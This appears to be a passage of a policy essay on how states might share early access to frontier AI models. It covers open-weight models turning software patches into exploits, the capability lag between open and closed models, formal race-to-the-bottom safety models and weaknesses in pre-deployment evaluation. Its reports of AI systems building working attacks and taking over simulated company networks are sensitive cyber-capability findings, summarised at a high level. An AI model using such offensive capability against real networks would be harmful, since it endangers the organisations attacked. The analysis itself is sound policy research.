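The most serious objection is that publishing a software fix helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had a similar result with Mythos Preview, which built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes.

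If A's early work leads to a public fix in week 6 and B is slow to install it, B may be attacked through that flaw sooner than if nobody had found it. This risk is more a reason to keep the gap between members short and install fixes quickly than to refuse early access altogether. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to install fixes within hours, and even the six weeks in the example is long by that standard.

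### How long the head start lasts

A head start ends once an equally good open-weight model appears, so the lag between open-weight and closed models is a rough measure of how long it lasts.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on an index of general ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a gap of four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

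The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as analysing a program or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

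Later estimates mostly fall within the same range. In October, Lee and Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the cyber ability of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. In December, an NCSC official cited a lag of four to six months and expected open models to match OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in cyber ability during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

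It is less clear whether an open model has yet matched Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models of similar ability had arrived five months after Mythos Preview was announced. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, though they had also tested the model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so Lee and Barry's lag of six to seven months puts it at the level of January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. By that measure, GLM-5.3 still fell short of Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers also found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, far behind the leading American models at building attacks, although it did better than GLM-5.2.

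Four to seven months is about 17 to 30 weeks, which corresponds to the last two rows of the table. A state that can repair its software in six weeks is safe at both ends of this range, even if it waits eight weeks for the model. A state that needs twenty weeks is exposed at the short end even without a wait, and waiting eight weeks adds eight weeks of exposure. Eight weeks is roughly the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the admission of the first large group of foreign members in June.

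These figures cover only models that anyone can download. A hostile state with good laboratories of its own, or with stolen weights, may reach the same capabilities sooner. But a state with priority access to every new model stays four to seven months ahead of open-weight models for as long as the arrangement lasts.

A company that publishes weights can also give defenders some time. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That would not be enough time for either state in the example.

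### Economic advantage that lasts

A temporary lead in AI can have lasting effects in markets that reward only the first to arrive. Suppose two drug companies in different countries are looking for the same compound, and one gets a better AI model for research eight weeks before the other. If those weeks let it file the patent first, it keeps the patent even after its competitor gets the same model. A government that expects many such contests will want its companies to get new models early.

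In these contests, the value comes from having the model before others do. Most economic uses are more like crop advice, which is just as useful when a neighbour has the same model.

Sceptics can reply that a four-month lead is too short to matter, and that latecomers pay less. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, cost $15.17. These were cybersecurity tasks, so the saving may differ on other work. But a company that can save 60 per cent by waiting four months has little reason to ask its government to press for early access. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

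Early access also gives users no share of the income from selling a model. A partner state with two months' priority would still pay for its subscription. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer other countries, predicts that the great wealth from advanced AI will go to its developers and their host governments.

### Military advantage over a rival

For armed forces, most of an advanced model's value comes from having it first, because a tool for weapons research or for breaking into networks gives no edge over an enemy who also has it. The leading state therefore wants to receive the model early and make its rival wait.

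*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power sharing, which changes it. If the United States asked China to stop developing the most advanced systems and offered only benefits in return, China might fear that the United States would break the deal once it had a decisive lead. The essay suggests that in a tense period China might even attack American data centres first. This is speculation, but it shows why a promise of later access may not reassure a military rival.

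A lead of a few months in AI would probably matter little for tanks and aircraft, because armed forces take years to buy equipment and train people to use it. It could matter more for computer networks, where an attack can take hours.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a test on a well-secured simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, Help Net Security reports. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and the network had no human defenders, so the result does not show that the models could reliably break into a ministry. But it does show that models can go from always failing to always succeeding at a task within one generation. A state with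 an eight-week lead could in principle enter many networks and still be inside them when its rival caught up.

### Influence over standards

People tend to write tests for systems they have worked with, and the first tests often become standard because they are hard to change later. A government that wants a say in how the world tests frontier models may therefore want its experts to have early access to them. *Sharing the AI Windfall* includes "seats at the table" among the things the United States could offer, such as an invitation to add to the tests that American models undergo. The essay treats seats with real decision-making power as power sharing, since they could let a state block a release as well as learn about the model.

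The deadline here is the date on which the standard is settled. Twenty countries could all have access before then without harming one another, so the value comes mainly from having the technology in time. However, they would compete if they wanted different standards. For example, a country whose companies sell cloud computing might favour a security test that its own data centres pass easily, and would prefer its competitors' experts to arrive late.

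Early access probably does not bring much influence by itself, though. The European Union wrote a code of practice for general-purpose AI although most of the leading models came from American companies, and its large market gives those companies a reason to pay attention. The UK had early access and experienced testers, but the US government still tried to move it down the queue in September.

### Insurance against later refusal

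A supplier that grants access to a model now may refuse it later, but a state can keep some of what it obtains in the meantime. By this reasoning, a government should accept a model as soon as anyone offers one, even if it has no urgent need.

The order of June 2026 made the first premise easy to believe. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 raised concerns about relying on American AI and gave Chinese companies an opening abroad, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). (Zhipu is the Chinese name of Z.ai.)

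The second premise is only partly true. If a ministry loses access to a model it used through an interface, it keeps its repaired software and whatever its staff have learned, but by then it may have stopped looking for alternatives. An open-weight model is better protection because nobody can take it away, so a state that mainly fears being refused access might sensibly accept one that is four to seven months behind the frontier.

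A state that wants advanced AI as insurance benefits from secure access to it, whether or not other states have it too. But fear of being refused can make such states compete, just as depositors in a bank run rush to withdraw their money before it runs out, without wishing each other harm. If governments expect Washington to admit ten partners and then close the programme, each has a reason to try to join before the others.

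### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about how much states mind a rival's gains. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) argued that a state may reject even an agreement that everyone would keep, because a partner that gains more from it could become a stronger enemy later. Grieco was answering scholars who saw cheating as the main obstacle to agreements between states. In his formula, a state's payoff is its own gain minus k times the gap between its partner's gain and its own, where k measures how much the state minds the gap. He expected k to be higher towards an old adversary than towards an ally, and higher in security matters than in economic ones.

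A simpler version makes the effect easier to see:

payoff = own gain − k × rival's gain

(Both versions rank offers the same way. A k of 4 in Grieco's formula corresponds to 0.8 here, and a k of 0.25 to 0.2.) Suppose a laggard can reject an agreement, which leaves both it and its rival with zero, or accept one of three access schedules. The numbers are again invented.

| Schedule | Laggard's gain | Leader's gain | Laggard's payoff, k = 0.2 | Laggard's payoff, k = 0.8 |
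|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader first, laggard eight weeks later | 40 | 60 | 28 | −8 |
| Both at once | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Both six months from now | 30 | 30 | 24 | 6 |

Suppose a state's payoff is its own gain minus k times its rival's gain. A lagging state with a k of 0.2 accepts all three schedules. With a k of 0.8, it rejects the eight-week wait, even though it would gain 40 units, because its rival would gain 60. It rejects that schedule whenever k is above two-thirds, the value at which 40 − k × 60 equals zero. With a k of 0.8, it would also rather have both states wait six months than be eight weeks behind. If both states have a k of 1, their payoffs always add up to zero, so no schedule can leave both better off.

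In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal showed that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation most between two states, and that the effect shrinks quickly as more states join. For example, a laggard with four rivals might spread its k of 0.8, the weight it puts on their gains, evenly at 0.2 each. If it waits eight weeks behind one rival and the other three get nothing, the deal is worth 40 − 0.2 × 60, or 28, and the laggard accepts. If all four rivals would gain 60 whether or not it joins, accepting is worth −8 and staying out is worth −48, so a state may join because it worries about its rivals' gains.

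Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked why a state should care about the gap in gains. The states in his model want only their own gains, but one that has pulled ahead may later attack the other. If a state would lose little enough by fighting to make war worthwhile, an unequal gain is dangerous and cooperation fails. The same unequal deal becomes acceptable if war would be too destructive for either state to exploit the gap by attacking. In the formula, k is therefore higher when force is usable.

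Neither argument was about AI, and each fits some cases better than others. Snidal's fits a dozen allies waiting for an American model better than it fits the United States and China, the two states with most of the frontier companies. Powell's offers some hope for those two, because nuclear weapons make a war between them extremely destructive. But states break into each other's networks in peacetime with few consequences, so a state could use an eight-week lead in a flaw-finding model even when it could not use its army. *Sharing the AI Windfall* also speculates that extremely advanced AI could make the leading state immune to nuclear attack. If a rival came to believe that the leader could once again use force without suffering much harm, it would have reason to refuse a schedule it had accepted a year earlier.

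## How a race for first place lowers safety effort

A government that skips tests to use a new AI system before its rival keeps the whole benefit of being early, but if the system then causes damage in both countries, the rival suffers part of the harm. Several formal models describe this trade-off. Most concern teams or states that race to build a dangerous technology rather than to receive one from a supplier, so their results need some adapting before they apply to early-access terms.

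### The basic model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set up the simplest version, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and equipment, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions cost speed, so

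score = c − s

and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

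Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can only win by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore undercuts the leader whenever s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is the same as s being greater than Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader has to stop at

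leader's safety = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The table shows the result for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Laggard's payoff, whether it undercuts or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.05 |

A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team would give up to make its AI completely safe. If complete precautions took ten weeks, the leader would be two weeks ahead, and would spend five weeks on precautions at the lower level of enmity and two and a half at the higher one. Reducing precautions leaves both teams worse off. At an enmity of 0.8, the leader has an expected payoff of 0.25 and the laggard 0.05, but they would get 1 and 0.2 if both could commit to complete safety.

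Leads differ from race to race, and teams do not always know how large they are. If capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average risks of disaster:

| Each team knows the capability of | Two teams, e = 0.4 | Two teams, e = 0.8 | Five teams, e = 0.4 | Five teams, e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody, not even itself | 0% | 38% | 50% | 75% |
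| itself only | 52% | 63% | 68% | 80% |
| every team | 35% | 59% | 60% | 79% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk in every row, and in this case so does having more teams. The risk is lowest when teams do not know where they stand in the race, because a team in that position cannot tell whether cutting corners would let it win, but it does know that doing so would make its own AI more dangerous.

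The risk also depends on how much cutting corners helps a team win. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, skill decides more races, and the risk for two fully informed teams drops to 19 per cent at the lower enmity and 35 per cent at the higher one. Nobody has measured enmity or capability on these scales, so the figures show only the direction of the effect and are not forecasts for any real race.

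### Giving the loser a share

Since the leader's safety is Δ/e, anything that makes losing less painful should make the race safer. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) apply this idea to a windfall clause, a commitment AI companies could make, before anyone knows who will win, to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The loser does not receive the money, but may prefer that it go to those causes rather than stay with the winner.

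They add two quantities to the model. One is τ, the share of the prize that the winner gives away. The other, written d here, measures how bad the donation looks to the companies, on the same scale as enmity. The companies then behave as if enmity were

effective enmity = e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

With the same lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.8 and a d of 0.4, the results are:

| Share given away | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
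|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| half | 0.5 | 60% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| five-sixths | 0.2 | 0% | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The winner gives away five-sixths of the prize but is still more than twice as well off as it would be without the promise, because without it the winner would probably have destroyed the prize. In this example, the leader gains from such a clause as long as d is below 0.8, so the companies don't need to care much about the good causes.

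Giving the loser a share of the prize directly should also work, although Bova and colleagues do not model it. If the winner gives up a quarter of the prize, and dislikes the rival having that quarter as much as e implies, effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Donating half the prize to good causes has the same effect.

Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has joined. A leader so far ahead that it can already maintain complete safety would gain nothing from the clause and would refuse to join. They also acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. A treaty without an outside enforcer would be even weaker, and a military lead is harder to share than profits.

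### From prizes to access rights

An agreement about access to AI can change how much the first state gains over the others. If the first state to put a new AI system to work gets sole use of it for a year, coming second is worth less. This raises enmity, as the model defines it, and gives states less reason to test carefully. If the agreement guarantees the second state the same system soon afterwards, that state loses less by coming second. Exclusive priority should therefore lower safety effort, and shared access should raise it. This is an inference from the papers' models, because neither paper considers an access agreement.

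In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), enmity can be high because two states are old rivals or because losing would do great harm, so it does not require hatred. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks over the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter rivals would take few risks to be first with a slightly better fighter jet. A treaty can hardly turn rivals into friends, but it can affect how much a state loses by coming second.

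The inference depends partly on the state that comes second believing that it will get access, and after the American order of June 2026 many states would hesitate to believe this. Also, if the leader shares the technology itself, its lead may shrink along with the prize for coming first. If shared access halves enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 but also halves the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety stays at 0.25.

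How much a race lowers safety effort also depends on who is harmed when something goes wrong. The race models assume a disaster that hits every state, such as an AI system escaping control and spreading through foreign networks. If a ministry's untested AI system can damage only its own tax records, the ministry bears all the harm and has a strong reason to test even in a race. The argument against exclusive priority is therefore stronger for AI systems that could cause harm across borders than for ordinary office software.

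### When it helps to know the rival's strength

In the basic model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave more to luck. In their version of the race, between two states, the probability that state A wins depends on its lead in performance (capability minus safety) and on a number m, the decisiveness of the race:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × A's lead))

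With a lead of 0.2, A wins about 60 per cent of the time if m is 2 and 88 per cent of the time if m is 10. Reducing safety effort does more to raise a state's chance of winning when m is 10, so decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a technology to be more decisive when it improves on an existing one, because research then leads more predictably to success. When scientists still have to search widely for an idea that works, a weaker state may find one first by luck.

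Revealing capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous. If states discover that they are far apart, the laggard has little hope of winning and both can take more care. If they discover that they are close, they may cut safety sharply to win. In one set of simulations with an enmity of 0.9, openness was safer than secrecy when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when m was higher. In the basic model at maximum enmity, openness is never safer than secrecy once capabilities range at least as widely as safety does.

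Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans learned of their mistake, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. Openness might have prevented the rush. The opposite happened with satellites. The United States had given its satellite programme little priority until Sputnik's launch in October 1957 showed how well the Soviets were doing. It then sped up the programme and launched its own satellite four months later.

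These cases show that the two effects are possible, but they do not test the model. Missile numbers and launch dates are weak evidence of how much safety either side gave up, and both governments had other reasons to hurry, including prestige.

The result matters for access because testing access also reveals capabilities. Suppose the United States let Chinese experts test a new American model. The Chinese government might give up trying to overtake it soon if the experts found it far better than any Chinese model, but might tell Chinese companies to skip a few weeks of checks if they found it only slightly better. A country offering access could not be sure beforehand whether the test would slow the race or speed it up. This is again an inference, since nobody in the model of the race chooses what to reveal.

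Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care and the risk rises. This version probably fits early access better than the basic one, because a state that receives a model eight weeks late will normally still deploy it, and its deployment can go wrong too.

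### The laggard who gambles

In the models so far, each state chooses its level of safety once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft), two states decide again in every period. A state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Its knowledge grows by chance, so a state that is behind may catch up by waiting. A disaster hurts both states, and each would rather lose the race than suffer one.

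The laggard's choice depends on enmity and on how far behind it is. If enmity is only moderate, or if the laggard has little chance of winning even with a risky deployment, it waits. If enmity is high and the laggard is close enough that a risky deployment might win, it deploys a system it barely understands, because the leader would probably win while it waited. If the laggard catches up, it becomes more careful because it can now win without gambling, so a tie can be safer than a small gap.

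In the basic model, the leader's safety falls to zero as the gap closes. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, states can wait and learn, so two equal states have a way to compete other than cutting safety further.

An access schedule could leave a state just far enough behind that it takes dangerous risks to catch up. Suppose an agreement keeps a hostile rival eight weeks behind the leader, and the rival has decent models of its own. If it could overtake the leader only by skipping proper testing, it may put an unfinished domestic model on its military networks instead of waiting for the better one. A friendly state in the same position would probably wait, so a treaty that includes both allies and rivals may need different schedules for them.

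A second result concerns attempts to make the technology itself safer. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, each use of the most powerful available version carries some risk of disaster:

- Above about 20 per cent, neither the leader nor the laggard deploys as long as there is a gap between them.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still holds back, but the leader does not.
- Below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they can.

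Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would start using a version they had avoided. A much larger improvement would make everyone safer. When enmity between the states is higher, safety improvements start to make a disaster less likely sooner.

These thresholds hold for one choice of numbers and for the least dangerous equilibrium, in which states coordinate on as little risk as their incentives allow, though real states may take more. The effect is plausible, since people often take more risks with safer equipment, but it is a poor reason to leave a model dangerous. It suggests that safety research works best when something else, such as an agreed date for first use, keeps states from using all of the added safety to move faster.

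### Three companies and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper from November, describes a race between three AI companies. The race begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any one company wipes out all three.

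The racing companies get through this period in 18 months. The period lasts 69 months under a common rule that sets the same research share for all of them, at the level that maximises their joint profits.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race for a smaller prize | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
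| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan explains the gap by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A racing company needs about 8.3 per cent. Of this, 0.75 percentage points make up for the later profits, three times as much as under the common rule, because the company bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The other 7.5 points make up for the customers it would lose to the other two companies by slowing down.

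The two forces strengthen each other, so the effect attributed to each depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk, and removing it second closes 39 per cent, for an average of 65 per cent.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk as assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that the prize makes up half of what the companies stand to gain, that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and that they discount future profits by 3 per cent a year. He then adjusts how strongly the market rewards an early arrival until the companies in the model choose that share of computing power. Only the 69 months are a result of the model, and they depend on all of these inputs.

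The results depend most on the danger level. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 per cent, racing and the common rule differ by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest explains less than half of the difference on average. The calibration breaks down if that risk is below about 12 per cent or if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.

The second row of the table is the most relevant to access agreements. Gan reduces the prize from half to a quarter of what the companies stand to gain and leaves everything else unchanged. The race slows by eleven months and the risk falls by 26 points. These changes are in the direction one would expect from the windfall-clause model, although the two models work quite differently.

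Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its research findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. Publication must also be complete, and a delay gives the publishing company a head start of the same length, which brings back part of the contest. If this carries over to states, guaranteed access after eight weeks would reduce the pressure to hurry, but by less than same-day access would.

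Here too, companies use part of the gain from safety improvements to go faster. When Gan makes safety research 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the companies kept their old pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. For a similar reason, he expects that the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race. If only one company slows to the coordinated level, the industry gets just 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

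Governments may not behave like the companies in the model, which care about profits and ignore any harm outside the industry. A government would presumably count the deaths of its own citizens, which should make it slower. But it may also fear a rival's victory more than a company does, which would make it faster.

### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race, since models can only show how they would behave if they followed their incentives. The experiment paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But the more often players chose the unsafe option, the more likely they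 were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

A player who always chose the unsafe option had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent risk of a setback, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when this risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. People's willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

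Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. The clearest was that players imitated their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen the unsafe option, a player's odds of choosing it too were 84 to 90 per cent higher, depending on the statistical model.

Falling behind had a weaker effect. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 per cent in one model and 27 per cent in the other. The first result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the second was not (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest that being ahead, rather than behind, made another unsafe choice slightly more likely.

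The title therefore overstates the findings. Searching data for patterns after the original predictions have failed will sometimes turn one up by chance, so another experiment would have to confirm the effect of falling behind. The players also risked only their own winnings, while the formal models are about disasters that everyone shares. Still, the finding on imitation is fairly strong. It suggests that if one recipient under an access agreement skips its tests and the others hear of it, they may do the same, even if their position in the race has not changed.

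### Could self-interest favour a pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant work) could serve each state's own interest. In their model, two states choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A state gains 1 if it wins safely and loses W, the winner's advantage, if it comes second. If there is a catastrophe, every state loses C.

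In a simplified version of the argument, two equally capable states compete, W is 1 so that the winner takes everything, and a state that races while the other pauses always wins. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, worth 0.5. A state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C. If C is above about 2.3, that payoff is less than 0.5, so neither state wants to break the pause.

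The assumption that separates this argument from the basic race model concerns how bad a disaster is. Armstrong and colleagues measure everything between a safe win and a disaster, and their examples use enmities of 0.5 and 1, which make losing half as bad as a disaster or equally bad. Roussel and colleagues let the catastrophe cost far more than winning could ever bring. The two scales can be converted into each other:

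e = W / (1 + C)

With a winner's advantage of 0.8 and the lead of 0.2 used earlier, the risk of disaster is 75 per cent when C is 0 (an enmity of 0.8), 50 per cent when C is 1, and zero when C is 3. So the basic model also predicts restraint once governments fear a disaster enough, and the disagreement is mostly about what governments believe.

Roussel and colleagues offer some evidence that fear of losing control is growing, including open letters by leading researchers and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. But public opinion may not predict how a defence ministry weighs a catastrophe against a rival's victory. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban. This is a reason to look closely at the choice of evidence, though it does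 not make the argument wrong.

A more serious objection is that the argument may fail once a race has begun. In the simplified example, suppose the other state is already racing. Joining the race is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, and pausing is worth −0.15C. The cost of catastrophe cancels out, so racing is better by 0.425 however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a draft on the race to human-level AI, builds a model on this cancellation and concludes that a greater shared danger does not deter states that are already racing.

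In Roussel and colleagues' full model, the cost does not cancel completely, because a state that pauses still has some chance of finishing first, and would then finish safely. That chance is larger for the leader, so the model includes a situation where the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing. A pause that benefits both states is easiest to reach before either has started to hurry. If both would prefer to pause but neither trusts the other, they also need a way to show that they have paused.

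The size of the prize matters on either view. Tan finds that sharing enough of it, or making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage, can stop states from racing when the expected result is a loss. In the simplified version of the moratorium game, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 reduces the C at which a mutual pause holds from about 2.3 to 1.3. A treaty that promised the first state exclusive use of a system would raise this threshold, so governments would have to fear a catastrophe more before they agreed to wait.

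## How deadlines and rivalry weaken evaluation before deployment

In the race models, safety is a single number that a state can lower to go faster. Once a frontier AI system is built, much of its safety depends on evaluation, which a government or company in a hurry can weaken without cancelling. It can set a short deadline, pick the quickest tester, deploy before the results arrive, or withhold its newest system from the tester.

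### From delivery to the decision to deploy

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and wants to release it in May. Four things should happen before the release:

1. The company chooses an evaluator and gives it access to the model, ideally including a version without safeguards, which shows what the model can do once somebody gets round them.
2. The evaluator runs its tests and checks any surprising results.
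3. The evaluator reports to the company, the company repairs what it can, and the evaluator tests the repaired model.
4. The company or a government decides whether to deploy the model, for whom and with which safeguards.

Competition can affect the choice of evaluator. If several national institutes could evaluate a model, a company with a release deadline would prefer the one that finishes soonest. An institute that depends on voluntary access also has a reason to be quick and agreeable, because a company that dislikes its methods may not submit its next model. No public case from 2026 shows a company choosing an institute for its leniency, so this risk is inferred from incentives.

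The company may also keep training the model after handing it over for testing, so the findings from March apply to a slightly different system from the one on sale in May. Or it may have a stronger model that it uses only internally and does not submit for testing.

A deadline shortens testing and can eliminate the repeat test. An evaluator who reports a weakness on the last day has no time to check whether the company's fix works. Treaties can contain deadlines too, such as the two-year limit that a state can invoke to hurry the rules on seabed mining.

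Finally, the company may deploy the model without waiting for the report. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can still add safeguards or switch it off if the report finds a problem. If the company has released the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### What American and British evaluators can demand

The main civilian evaluator in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

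Under the agreements, government experts can test models before public release, in classified settings if necessary, and developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. The announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements" as a result of the work, but mentions no power to delay a release.

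President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added an early-access period for the government. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release such a model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The details of the order matter for evaluation:

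- Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered the government three days would also comply.
- The threshold depends on a model's cyber capabilities. A model that was weak at hacking but helpful to somebody making a biological weapon might never reach it.
- Nothing in the order makes release wait for the results. It expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance.

A rejected draft from May allowed a period of up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. To see why the length matters, suppose testers have a fixed chance each week of finding a flaw they have not yet found. The chances in this table are invented.

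| Chance of finding the flaw each week | Found within 14 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 95% | over 99% |
| 20% | 36% | 62% | 94% |
| 5% | 10% | 20% | 48% |

Testers given 30 days instead of 90 are almost as likely to find obvious flaws, but less than half as likely to find the most obscure ones. A company could therefore truthfully report that testers found nothing serious in 30 days, even though they would probably have found something in 90.

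The same 30 days also give the government time to repair its own systems. The order tells agencies to strengthen government networks and to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair. The government may therefore be satisfied once its systems are repaired, even if the testers have not finished studying the model.

Companies may feel they have little choice about taking part. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that the framework could become nearly mandatory in practice, because refusing might attract national security scrutiny and harm a company's reputation. Ten days after the order, the administration used export controls to stop foreigners using two Anthropic models, which must have added to the pressure on other developers.

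Outsiders can hardly tell how well the White House's framework for testing AI models works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. An ally deciding whether to let its hospitals use an American model cannot rely on the American test, because it does not know what the test covered.

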